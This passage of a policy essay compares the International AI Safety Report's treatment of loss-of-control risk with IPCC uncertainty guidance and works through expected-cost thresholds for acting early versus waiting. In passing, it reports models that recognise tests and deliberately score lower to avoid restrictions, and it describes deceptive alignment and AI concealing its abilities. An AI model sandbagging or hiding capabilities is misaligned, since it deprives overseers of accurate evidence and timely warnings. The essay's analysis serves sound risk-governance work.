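The IPCC's treatment of the West Antarctic ice sheet is closer to the AI case, because scientists couldn't estimate a physical process. The sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. In its 2001 report, the IPCC judged the sheet stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might disintegrate later. While the 2007 report was being written, new observations showed that parts of the sheet were already losing ice relatively quickly, which existing models could not explain. The 2007 report gave no short-term or long-term forecast for West Antarctica.

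The table in the 2007 summary gives a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s across the six scenarios. According to its heading, these figures exclude "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Below the table, the summary says the upper limits would rise by another 0.1 to 0.2 metres if ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica increased in line with temperature. It adds that larger values could not be excluded, but that understanding was "too limited to assess their likelihood".

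*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn policymakers' attention to the expected outcomes and away from the extreme ones. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton University, had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. He and his colleagues noted that the 2007 figures had less uncertainty and a lower upper limit than those from 2001, even though scientists had just learned that they understood the ice less well than they had thought. They thought the IPCC could have used other methods, including expert elicitation, where the models failed.

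Some of the report's scientists called the criticism misleading. In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), Solomon, Alley and colleagues pointed to the qualifications in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that readers notice numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications, and that people were already citing 59 centimetres as the maximum without the caveat. In an interview with Peck (2007), Oppenheimer gave the example of Bjørn Lomborg, who was using the published range to argue that sea level rise was no great problem. Both sides had a point, since the summary included the caveat but many readers missed it.

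Pressure for consensus may not have been the main cause, however. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on IPCC documents and interviews with people involved. The authors agreed that the new data were the primary reason for dropping the forecast. The way the IPCC had chosen its writing teams and divided the subject between chapters made the uncertainty worse. Nobody interviewed about the case mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This complicates the charge that Oppenheimer, a co-author of both papers, had made five years earlier.

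O'Reilly and colleagues also found that other IPCC teams had published numbers despite little agreement. For climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, authors showed the full range of divergent results. Another working group gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level and stated its confidence in it. The panel's customs therefore didn't prevent the physical science team from doing something similar. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest the team could have published the range of possible figures and made its lack of consensus plain. The AI report's writers had much the same option.

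Scientific caution may also have contributed. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggest that it comes partly from norms such as restraint and moderation. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) recalled that researchers who played down the danger from climate change seemed to fare better when they applied for funding, though this was his impression and he gave no count. The tendency is harder to see in the AI report, which discusses human extinction openly. The one nominee who recorded a dissent found the report's tone too negative.

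The AI report avoided the problem with the 2007 table, because it gives no low figure for loss of control that people could quote without the caveat. But the 2026 edition does give many figures for things researchers can count, such as software vulnerabilities. If Oppenheimer and colleagues are right about how people read, a minister may remember those figures and forget the paragraph about loss of control.

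### Loss of control on the IPCC's scales

The ratings below are those the International AI Safety Report might have used if it had followed the IPCC's guidance. They are inferences from the wording of its editions, and its writers might have chosen others.

| Statement | Likely rating | What the guidance permits |
|---|---|---|
| The AI systems of May 2024 posed no significant risk of loss of control | High agreement, limited or medium evidence | A confidence level or a likelihood, if possible |
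| Unless progress is extremely rapid, the necessary capabilities are unlikely within the next several years | Unstated agreement, limited evidence | Separate ratings for this judgement and for the speed of progress |
| People will lose control of future AI systems | Low agreement, limited evidence | These two ratings, with no confidence level and no likelihood |

The last statement might not get even "low confidence", because Mastrandrea and colleagues also rule out a confidence level when scientists poorly understand the processes behind an outcome or can't measure them. In that case, they ask authors to explain the factors that govern the outcome and how they are related. The AI report already does much of this in its chapters on loss of control, so following the IPCC's guidance would probably have led to similar chapters, with a label showing how little evidence and agreement there was.

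Surveys of experts don't easily solve this problem. The guidance lets authors derive a likelihood from experts' views, but they would need high confidence in the result, which is hard to claim when AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely even after months of debate. A writer following the guidance could still report that half of the researchers who answered one question gave 5 percent or less, because that is a fact about those researchers, not an estimate of the likelihood itself. Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to include information about improbable but severe outcomes, in numbers if possible and otherwise in words.

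The IPCC guidance might also have changed how the AI report's writers worked. Under it, authors should decide early which subjects need a range of views and which need a joint judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. If the AI report's writers had done this, they would have had a small survey of their own estimates, whether or not they published it.

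### Where the comparison fails

The IPCC designed its vocabulary mainly for quantities, such as temperature and sea level. If it can't give a probability for a rise in sea level, it can still give the direction of the change and perhaps its order of magnitude (tens of centimetres, say, rather than metres). The AI report has no such scale for loss of control, so if its writers can't estimate the probability, they can only describe the risk and perhaps list warning signs.

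Climate scientists can also check some of their forecasts. The IPCC's projections since 1990 implied warming of about 0.15°C to 0.3°C per decade up to 2005, and the observed rate was about 0.2°C. This record gives readers a reason to trust the next forecast from similar models. The International AI Safety Report could build a record on shorter-term questions, such as how fast capabilities advance, but accurate forecasts on those would be only indirect evidence that it could estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

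AI research also moves much faster than climate science. In 2007 Oppenheimer and colleagues thought that governments might need a full climate assessment no more than once a decade, with shorter reports on special risks such as the ice sheets. The AI report needed its first update after nine months. It is hard to rate how far scientists agree when many of them haven't had time to read the evidence and dispute it.

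Approval also gives the IPCC's words political weight, because a government that has accepted "very likely" line by line can't easily disown it later. A likelihood in the AI report would have lacked that weight, since governments never approved the report and could much more easily have ignored a figure they disliked.

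## The evidence dilemma as advice without a probability

The 2025 report described the choice governments face as an "evidence dilemma" instead of giving a probability. If governments act early, on weak evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may have no time left to prepare. This advice is sound but incomplete, because choosing between the two options requires at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is and how likely a warning is to come in time.

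### From a principle to a dilemma

The term "evidence dilemma" doesn't appear in the interim report, which appeals to the precautionary principle in its conclusion. Bengio and the writing group argued that AI would probably affect many parts of life profoundly and that progress might remain rapid. They concluded that the principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. Neither premise is about the probability of a catastrophe. The conclusion didn't need a probability, because hardly anyone who thinks the chance is 1 percent would object to more research and discussion. But because the principle supports only mild measures here, it gives little help in deciding whether to take expensive ones.

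The interim report also warned that gaps in regulation are hard to fill afterwards, because a fix may be out of date by the time it takes effect. The January 2025 report added the drawbacks of acting too soon, which the precautionary principle tends to leave out. Its example of a fast-moving risk was cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of AI tools becoming available. The example illustrates speed well, but schools could still change their exams after the cheating had started. A society that had permanently lost control of AI could not correct its mistake in the same way.

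In its chapter on loss of control, the International AI Safety Report applied the dilemma more carefully. It argued that if the risk is substantial, avoiding it will take a lot of advance work, both on technical safety problems and on governments' ability to test and regulate AI. Waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time for this work, at least if progress was extremely rapid and "deceptive alignment" was common, meaning that AI systems seemed to share their developers' aims but didn't, in ways that were at first hard to detect. The report gave no probability for either condition. It also warned policymakers that preparation has costs and that the risk might never materialise.

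By 2026, helping policymakers through the evidence dilemma had become the stated aim of the whole report. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed its scope to focus on emerging risks, explaining that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest.

The warning about acting early also changed. The 2025 report said early measures could be "ineffective or unnecessary", while the 2026 introduction says "ineffective or even harmful". A measure is unnecessary if the danger isn't real, but it can be ineffective or harmful either way, so the new wording drops the one word that pointed to the question of likelihood. This may be an accident of drafting, but it is an odd omission in a report whose executive summary refers to institutions acting in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks.

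### When early action is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how much the choice depends on likelihood. Suppose a government can take an early measure that costs C, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, the measure averts an expected loss of B. Let p be the probability that it is real. Never acting costs p × B on average, so acting is better when

p > C / B

If C is 1 and B is 50, the threshold is 2 percent.

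However, few people propose never acting. The usual alternative is to wait for a warning and act then. Let q be the probability that, if the danger is real, the government gets a usable warning, meaning one that comes early enough for the same measure to work at the same cost. If the danger is real, a government that waits pays C with probability q and loses B with probability 1 − q. If the danger isn't real, it pays nothing. The average cost of waiting is therefore

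p × (qC + (1 − q)B)

Acting now costs C, so it beats waiting when

p > C / (B(1 − q) + qC)

If q is 0.8, the threshold is 1/10.8, or about 9 percent. A minister who puts p at 5 percent should reject the idea of never acting, but should still wait.

| Chance of a usable warning (q) | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 9.3% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 100% | Never |

A disagreement about p changes what ministers should do only if the estimates fall on different sides of the threshold. At a q of 80 percent, ministers who put p at 1 percent and 8 percent should both wait, and ministers who put it at 10 percent and 40 percent should both act now. Ministers at 8 percent and 10 percent nearly agree, but the first should wait and the second should act. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe run from well below 1 percent to 99 percent, so they fall on both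 sides of every threshold in the table between 2 and 29 percent.

A disagreement about q can matter just as much. Suppose acting now costs 1 and two ministers both put p at 5 percent. The first thinks a usable warning is 80 percent likely, so waiting has an expected cost of 0.54, and she should wait. The second thinks it is 50 percent likely, so waiting has an expected cost of about 1.28, and he should act now. Discussing the chance of catastrophe would not reveal why they disagree, because they have the same estimate of it.

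The values of B and C are invented, and only their ratio affects the result. If the measure were half as effective, or if harm it caused doubled C, the 9 percent threshold would rise to about 17 percent. The 2026 warning about ineffective or harmful interventions is therefore a good reason to require a higher p before acting, but it doesn't make p irrelevant.

A government can decide on some measures without settling the argument about p. Suppose q is 80 percent. If a measure averts a loss 1,000 times its cost, the threshold is only 0.5 percent, and most published estimates are above that. If it averts a loss only five times its cost, the threshold is 56 percent, and few estimates are that high. A government would most need a probability for the measures in between.

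Bengio and colleagues come close to acknowledging this in their list of evidence gaps on loss of control. They write that it is difficult to assess when AI models would be "sufficiently likely to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation", which is the threshold above in words. In the interim report, Bengio and the writing group had conceded that quantitative risk assessments too uncertain to rely on could still be "an important complement" in high-stakes decisions, partly because they make people's assumptions clear. By that standard, even a poor estimate of p would have been of some use to a government facing the dilemma.

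### The evidence about warnings

The editions contain much more evidence about q than about p. A usable warning requires at least that somebody notices the danger, that enough time is left, and that a company or government responds. If each of these has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, q is 0.8 cubed, or about 51 percent, and the threshold for acting now is about 4 percent.

The 2026 report gives reasons to worry about all three. Models recognise many tests, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Such a low score would reassure people when they should be concerned. Evaluators have designed tests to catch this behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues report that, in early results, these tests reduce it but don't eliminate it.

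The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The people who would have to respond may not have the evidence, because leading companies use more capable systems internally than they sell and keep much of what they learn about safety problems to themselves. These companies may also be reluctant to delay a product while a competitor releases one.

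Measures that produce more evidence about AI risks, such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, should also make a warning more likely. Bengio and colleagues note that several jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, had called for such measures and begun to introduce them. The measures were too recent for anyone to know how well they worked.

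The editions don't combine this evidence into an estimate of q, but a government could still use it. If a minister puts p at 8 percent and q at 80 percent, she should wait. If she then reads about models that hide their abilities and lowers q to 70 percent, the threshold falls to 6.4 percent, and she should act now even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed. In this respect, the 2026 report helps policymakers with the dilemma without giving a probability of catastrophe.

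The report's advice on the evidence dilemma would help more if it compared how much warning governments are likely to get of each risk. The 2026 report expects evidence about AI's effect on jobs to emerge gradually. Governments already collect employment figures, so a government that waits will probably see job losses in time to respond. Loss of control could come with much less warning, especially if AI systems conceal what they can do. Governments can act early or wait on either risk, but the argument for waiting is considerably stronger for jobs.

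### Rules for choosing without a probability

There are also decision rules for cases where nobody can supply a probability. The table below shows the losses from the earlier example.

| Choice | Danger not real | Danger real, usable warning | Danger real, no usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for a warning | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Never act | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The worst-case rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Acting now would lose at most 1, while each of the other two options could lose 50, so by this rule the government should act now.

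The least-regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between a result and the best one available in the same circumstances. If the danger isn't real, a government that acted now has lost 1 and could have lost nothing, so its regret is 1. If the danger is real and no warning comes, a government that waited has lost 50 and could have lost 1, so its regret is 49. The least-regret choice is again to act now.

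The two rules give different advice about very expensive measures. Suppose acting costs 30. The worst-case rule still favours acting, because losing 30 is better than losing 50. But the regret from acting unnecessarily is now 30, and the regret from waiting when action was needed is only 20, so the least-regret rule favours waiting.

Neither rule depends on p, so both can be used when p is unknown, but they lead to strange results. Both would select the measure that costs 1 even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. A government that followed them consistently would have to pay for protection against every disaster anyone could describe, as long as the protection cost much less than the disaster.

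Early action can also have a terrible worst case. A long halt to AI development might delay a medicine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. If that possibility adds a loss of 60 to the first row, the worst-case rule favours waiting. The rule's answer depends on which possibilities the government includes in the table. Most people would leave out those they consider too far-fetched, which means judging probability even if nobody writes down a number.

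A more reasonable method is for the government to take a range for p and check whether acting now would be better at the highest value it considers credible. With a q of 80 percent and a range for p of 1 to 5 percent, the loss from waiting is at most 0.54, so the government should wait. With a range of 1 to 20 percent, the loss could be 2.16, so it should act now. Scientists wouldn't need to give a single figure. They would only have to say whether 20 percent is a credible estimate, which a minister can't tell from the phrase "sufficiently likely" in the 2026 report.

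### Alarms and proof of safety

The 2025 report describes two kinds of policy that might make the dilemma less severe. One is for a company or government to decide in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears. The other is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

Policies of the first kind include "if-then commitments". One company, for example, promised to add several layers of protection as soon as it found that a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company can make this promise without estimating how likely an attack with such weapons is. The promise raises q in the calculation because the company has already agreed on its response when the warning comes.

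The alarm has to go off early enough for developers to build safeguards, however. Suppose AI systems become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the safeguards take 14 months to build. If the length of task they can complete doubles every seven months, it will quadruple in those 14 months, so the alarm has to go off at 10 hours. If progress becomes twice as fast, the alarm has to go off at 2.5 hours. To set the alarm, a company therefore has to forecast the speed of progress, even though it doesn't have to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

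Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the frameworks included commitments of this sort. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks differ in how often companies test their models and how much margin they leave between the early warning and the dangerous level. The developers who added safeguards as a precaution that year were acting on such commitments, in some cases after a new model triggered an early warning.

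The calculation has so far ignored the possibility that some of these warnings may be false alarms. If one in five harmless cases sets off a false alarm, a government that waits will sometimes adopt a measure it didn't need. This makes waiting a little less attractive and lowers the threshold for acting now from 9.3 percent to about 7.5 percent.

Warning thresholds are harder to set for loss of control than for help with weapons, because researchers don't agree on which combination of capabilities would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues add that even with agreed thresholds, capabilities may interact in ways that make it difficult to tell when a model has crossed one.

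The second kind of policy uses a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can't release the model, whereas under most current rules it can. In 2024, Bengio and the writing group also argued that because safety cases are easier to make for less capable systems, the method suits both slow and rapid progress, and a regulator doesn't have to predict which will happen.

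But a regulator still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A footnote in the interim report gives an example of a limit for nuclear plants, where the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant must be less than one in a million. If an AI regulator set a similar limit, developers would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which the report does not give.

Developers can avoid estimating a probability for as long as their systems are weak. Bengio and his colleagues give the example of a safety case showing that a system couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome even on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. That argument will fail for more systems as they become more capable. Developers will then have to argue that a system able to do serious harm is unlikely to do it, so they would need a probability at about the time the danger became serious.

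### How much evidence a government should demand

In 2025 researchers argued about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI. Stephen Casper, who worked on all three editions, wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They accepted that policy needs evidence, but argued that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. A harm that is new or hard to measure will produce less evidence than a familiar one, even if it is more serious. Companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems.

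Casper and his co-authors pointed out that other industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, citing tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985. They argued that AI regulation should first help people find and study the risks, and they listed 15 goals for doing so. The 2026 report cites their paper in its account of the evidence dilemma.

The historical comparison has a weakness, because by 1965 studies of large numbers of smokers had already provided strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Those who asked for more research were mostly disputing that evidence. The evidence on loss of control really is limited, and many of the people who say so have nothing to gain from delay. But the argument doesn't depend on motives, because a standard of proof that future risks can't meet will delay action on them even if everyone who defends it is sincere.

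It is also incomplete, since a standard can be too high only compared with a better one, and Casper and his co-authors don't give a number for the better one. The calculation above suggests how to find it. A government that insisted on being 95 percent sure would ask for far too much evidence before adopting a measure with a threshold of 9 percent, while a government that acted on a mere possibility would ask for too little before adopting one with a threshold of 56 percent. The right standard depends on the measure, so a single standard for all measures is unlikely to be right.

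*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, puts more emphasis on evidence. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also worked on all three editions, wrote it with 19 co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, who opposes the use of AI catastrophe probabilities in policy. They wanted scientific understanding and systematic analysis to guide AI policy, rather than hype. But they also argued that policy should help produce evidence faster, for example through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, and protection for outside researchers who look for flaws.

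The two papers warn against different things but recommend similar first steps, and the calculation helps to explain why. Suppose p is only 1 percent and better monitoring would raise q from 50 to 80 percent. The expected cost of waiting would fall from about 0.26 to about 0.11, so a government should be willing to pay up to 0.15 for the monitoring, about a seventh of what early action would cost. People who think the danger is unlikely can support monitoring as readily as those who think it is likely, although they may disagree about the budget.

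A sceptic could reply that testing and reporting rules take up engineers' and officials' time, and may be harder for a small company to bear than a large one. Someone very worried could object that more monitoring gives governments an excuse to put off decisions. They could add that if q can't rise much, because capable systems will hide what they can do, the money would be better spent on early action. Both objections are reasonable, and both are about the size of p, q or C.

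### Whether there is a dilemma at all

The evidence dilemma can be posed for any imagined disaster. A government that builds defences against an alien invasion may waste its money, and one that waits until the aliens arrive will be too late. This choice is easy because an invasion is so unlikely. If p were one in a million in the earlier example, waiting would have an expected cost of about 0.00001, against 1 for acting now. So when Bengio and his colleagues say that loss of control presents policymakers with a dilemma, they seem to assume that its probability isn't negligible. They don't say how high they think it is, or defend the assumption with a figure.

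One reply is that the dilemma is about AI risks in general, and the assumption is plainly true for those that have already caused harm, such as cyberattacks. But this reply doesn't work for loss of control, because experts dispute whether that danger exists.

A better reply is that the International AI Safety Report does give reasons to take loss of control seriously. It describes AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and capabilities that are improving in relevant areas. The case of the aliens has no counterpart to either. The argument is also conditional, since the 2025 report says that the risk would require a lot of advance work "if" it was in fact substantial. A reader who thinks that it isn't can accept everything the report says about the dilemma and conclude that waiting is fine.

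That makes the dilemma easier to defend but less useful as advice, because the readers who most need help don't know whether the condition is true. The writers could have helped them with a very rough statement. For example, if most of the writers believed that the chance of losing control of AI by 2050 was above 1 percent, they could have said so without agreeing on an exact probability.

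## The forecasts and scenarios of 2026

The 2026 report gives numerical forecasts for AI's mathematical ability, its electricity use and the speed of AI research, but none for a catastrophe. In his foreword, Bengio writes that his team drew on new research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to offer "more specific scenarios and forecasts". Some of the forecasts are probabilities from very small groups of people, so the weakness of expert surveys can't fully explain why the report has no estimates for loss of control.

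### What the forecasts are about

Most of the forecasts are in the section on AI capabilities by 2030. Bengio and colleagues took some from surveys of experts, while the others extend recent trends.

| Subject | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Forecasting Research Institute study of experts | An even chance of 55% by 2027 and of 75% by 2030 |
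| AI's share of US electricity consumption at the end of 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts | 7.4% in the median scenario |
| Six years of AI progress within two years | Pilot study of AI forecasting experts and superforecasters | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| The same, if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | The same pilot study | 18% |
| Computing power for the largest training runs by 2030 | Trend | 125 times as much, or roughly 3,000 times |
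| Length of software tasks that AI can complete | Trend | Several hours by 2027, several days by 2030 |
| Electrical power for the largest training runs in 2030 | Trend | 4 to 16 gigawatts |
| Cost of the largest training runs | Trend | Over $1 billion by 2027 |

Only the pilot study gives the probability of a particular event. An even chance of 55 percent accuracy is just a median forecast, meaning the experts thought a higher score about as likely as a lower one. Bengio and his co-authors don't say how many experts answered the institute's questions on mathematics and electricity, or how the institute combined their answers.

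The trend forecasts are rougher than they look. According to the summary box, the computing power for the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the main text puts the increase at roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the two figures may start from different years. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the difference. They published two projections that differ by a factor of 24, so they can't have left out a probability of catastrophe just because it would be imprecise.

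The risk chapters have many measurements but hardly any forecasts. One study found that AI-generated content changes people's beliefs by about 1.8 percentage points more for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. Combined with the two projections above, that would mean a further 4 to 6 points of belief change by 2030. The International AI Safety Report doesn't include this calculation, and it gives reasons why persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory. It gives no numerical forecast of harm from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

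They do grade likelihood in words when they assess past events. In a table on cyber threats, they judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to the high level of influence operations. They consider its contribution to data and password theft limited. They give a reason for each judgement, such as reports from several sources that attackers had used AI.

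The introduction to the risk chapters calls understanding the likelihood of risks "essential" for managing them. It also warns that including a risk doesn't necessarily mean it is likely. The warning is fair, but it leaves readers to work out for themselves which risks are likely.

### The pilot study and its missing half

The figures on faster progress come from the pilot that METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). METR asked 8 people with experience of forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters for the probability that, before 2029, AI would advance as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

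METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a developer doubles its computing power and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given performance, effective compute grows fourfold.

The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups then considered a future in which AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. Bengio and colleagues report that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" without saying which forecasters, so a reader could easily conclude that the experts had lowered their estimate from 20 percent to 18.

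One changed answer can also move a median of eight answers a lot, because the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth when they are ranked. If those two were 10 and 30 percent, the median would be 20 percent, but it would fall to 11 if the person who said 30 changed their answer to 12. METR warned that the experts were not a representative sample, that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and that the results were only suggestive. The 2026 report calls the study a pilot but doesn't mention its size.

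METR also asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed that progress would speed up threefold or tenfold, but the gap between them remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and thought that physical barriers and human intervention would probably prevent the extreme outcomes.

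The 2026 report gives these figures neither in its section on future capabilities nor in its chapter on risks. It therefore leaves out estimates of large-scale harm from a source it already cites. The reason may be editorial, since the report cites the pilot in a passage on how fast AI research might go. A doubling of energy consumption is also not necessarily a harm. But the omitted figures would have helped a minister understand the disagreement. The two groups gave similar probabilities of a threefold acceleration if AI outperformed researchers on month-long projects, but very different probabilities for what would happen to the world.

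### Four scenarios without probabilities

The scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper by six OECD staff members (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four ways AI could develop, and the 2026 report summarises each alongside a historical comparison.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
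| Progress slows | Are useful assistants for clearly defined tasks | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | The power of computer chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020, which improved faster and faster |

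Hobbs and colleagues state that probabilities "are not assigned" to the scenarios because the future of AI is so uncertain. They interviewed experts, reviewed research and extended past trends, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to discount any of the four scenarios. The experts had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress. Scenarios are commonly used without probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the UK government's science office (GO-Science), likewise describes its scenarios as tools for testing policies and "not predictions".

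A government can use such scenarios to check whether a plan would work in all four futures. They are less helpful for deciding how much to spend preparing for each. Some readers will treat the four as equally likely, as users of the climate panel's emission scenarios sometimes did, and so give "progress accelerates" a 25 percent chance. That is higher than the probability either group in METR's pilot gave to a threefold acceleration. The two events aren't the same, but a reader told only that the scenarios are "plausible" can't tell whether 25 percent is too high.

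The 2025 report's judgement about loss of control depended on whether progress was "extremely rapid", a term it didn't define. The four scenarios in the 2026 report could have fixed this, because they describe progress in reasonably concrete terms. But the 2026 report dropped the conditional judgement, and its chapter on loss of control doesn't use the scenarios.

The likelihood of loss of control looks easy to judge in at least one of the four scenarios. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 will have roughly the capabilities of those in 2025. Bengio and colleagues judged the 2025 systems too weak to cause loss of control, so loss of control by 2030 would be very unlikely in that scenario. The likelihood is harder to judge in each faster scenario, and hardest in a variant of the fastest that Hobbs and colleagues call "superintelligence". The 2026 report leaves out that variant and the seven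 others in the OECD paper.

### Citing a number without adopting it

When a report states that experts gave an event a 20 percent chance, it makes a claim about the experts, which is true if they gave that answer, even if the answer was foolish. If AI progress speeds up threefold before 2029, the International AI Safety Report will not have gotten the probability wrong, because it never gave one of its own.

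This has practical advantages for a large group of authors. More than 30 writers can agree that a survey is worth citing without agreeing on a probability, and readers can look up who gave the answer. But a minister still doesn't learn whether the writers think 20 percent is reasonable. The writers also use judgement when they choose which numbers to cite, as they did with the two halves of METR's pilot.

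The sources are not entirely separate from the report. Hobbs and colleagues name nine outside experts who contributed substantially to the scenarios. One is Bengio, and six others were senior advisers to the 2026 report. Hobbs and colleagues also thank the report's two lead writers for their input. The OECD paper carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, and the 2026 report has a similar disclaimer about its contributors and supporting governments. So a scenario can appear in two official-looking documents without any institution endorsing it.

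Readers will be able to check forecasts of capabilities, such as AI's share of US electricity consumption in 2030, which is one good reason to cite them and leave out forecasts of catastrophe. That reason is weaker for METR's extreme events, because they involve the world's energy consumption, which statisticians already measure every year.

### Risk thresholds that measure capability

The 2026 report's discussion of quantitative risk assessment mostly describes what AI companies do. Bengio and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A risk threshold is the limit between acceptable and unacceptable risk, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model helps someone kill more than a thousand people.

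The numbers in the frameworks usually measure what a model can do. For example, the AI company Magic sets thresholds for scores on capability tests, and xAI uses scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company adds safeguards when a model scores 50 percent on a test of hacking skill. Engineers can measure the score in an afternoon, which is an advantage. But the company hasn't said whether that score means one more serious attack per year or a thousand, so nobody can tell whether the limit is strict or lax.

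Some companies define the risk they will accept as "marginal risk", the amount a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Small additions can accumulate even if each release passes this test. For example, if the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1 percent, and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level, it will reach about 2.6 percent after ten releases.

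Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. The evidence gaps they list include how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks. A regulator who wanted to set a quantitative limit would therefore struggle both to choose the limit and to tell whether a model exceeds it.

### From test scores to expected harm

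SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to solve the second problem by connecting test scores to estimates of harm. Malcolm Murray, who works there, was one of the three chapter leads of the 2026 report.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) recommends dividing the path to a harm into steps that researchers can measure. This can reveal a bottleneck, a step where attackers rarely succeed without AI and a model's help therefore matters much more than elsewhere. Many AI risks have no precedent, so the first estimates have to rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probabilities from experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert elicitation for nuclear power plants.

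*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to cyberattacks, roughly as follows:

1. The researchers choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. They estimate the risk without AI, with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. They choose test results that indicate how much a model could help, and have people and language models estimate how each part of the risk changes with those results.
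4. They combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and draw random samples from it to get a range of possible results.

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack five hospitals a year. An attack has three steps, with success rates of 50, 20 and 40 percent, so 4 percent of attacks succeed. If a successful attack costs £1 million, the expected harm is

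200 × 5 × 0.04 × £1 million = £40 million a year

Suppose AI doubles the success rate of the second step, the bottleneck, and makes attacks easy enough to attract 50 more groups. The expected harm rises to £100 million, 2.5 times as much as before. If the experts put the second step's new success rate anywhere from 25 to 60 percent, the expected harm lies between £62.5 million and £150 million. A government could plan with that range, and could also see that protecting hospitals at the second step would help more than arresting a few of the groups.

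The method would be much harder to apply to loss of control. Criminals were attacking computers long before they had AI, so researchers can start from a record of attacks and estimate how much worse AI makes them. Loss of control has no such baseline, because the risk doesn't exist without AI. Researchers would have to estimate every step in the chain by judgement, and the result would probably be about as wide as the range of opinions behind it. It would also be awkward to have a language model estimate the chance that language models escape human control.

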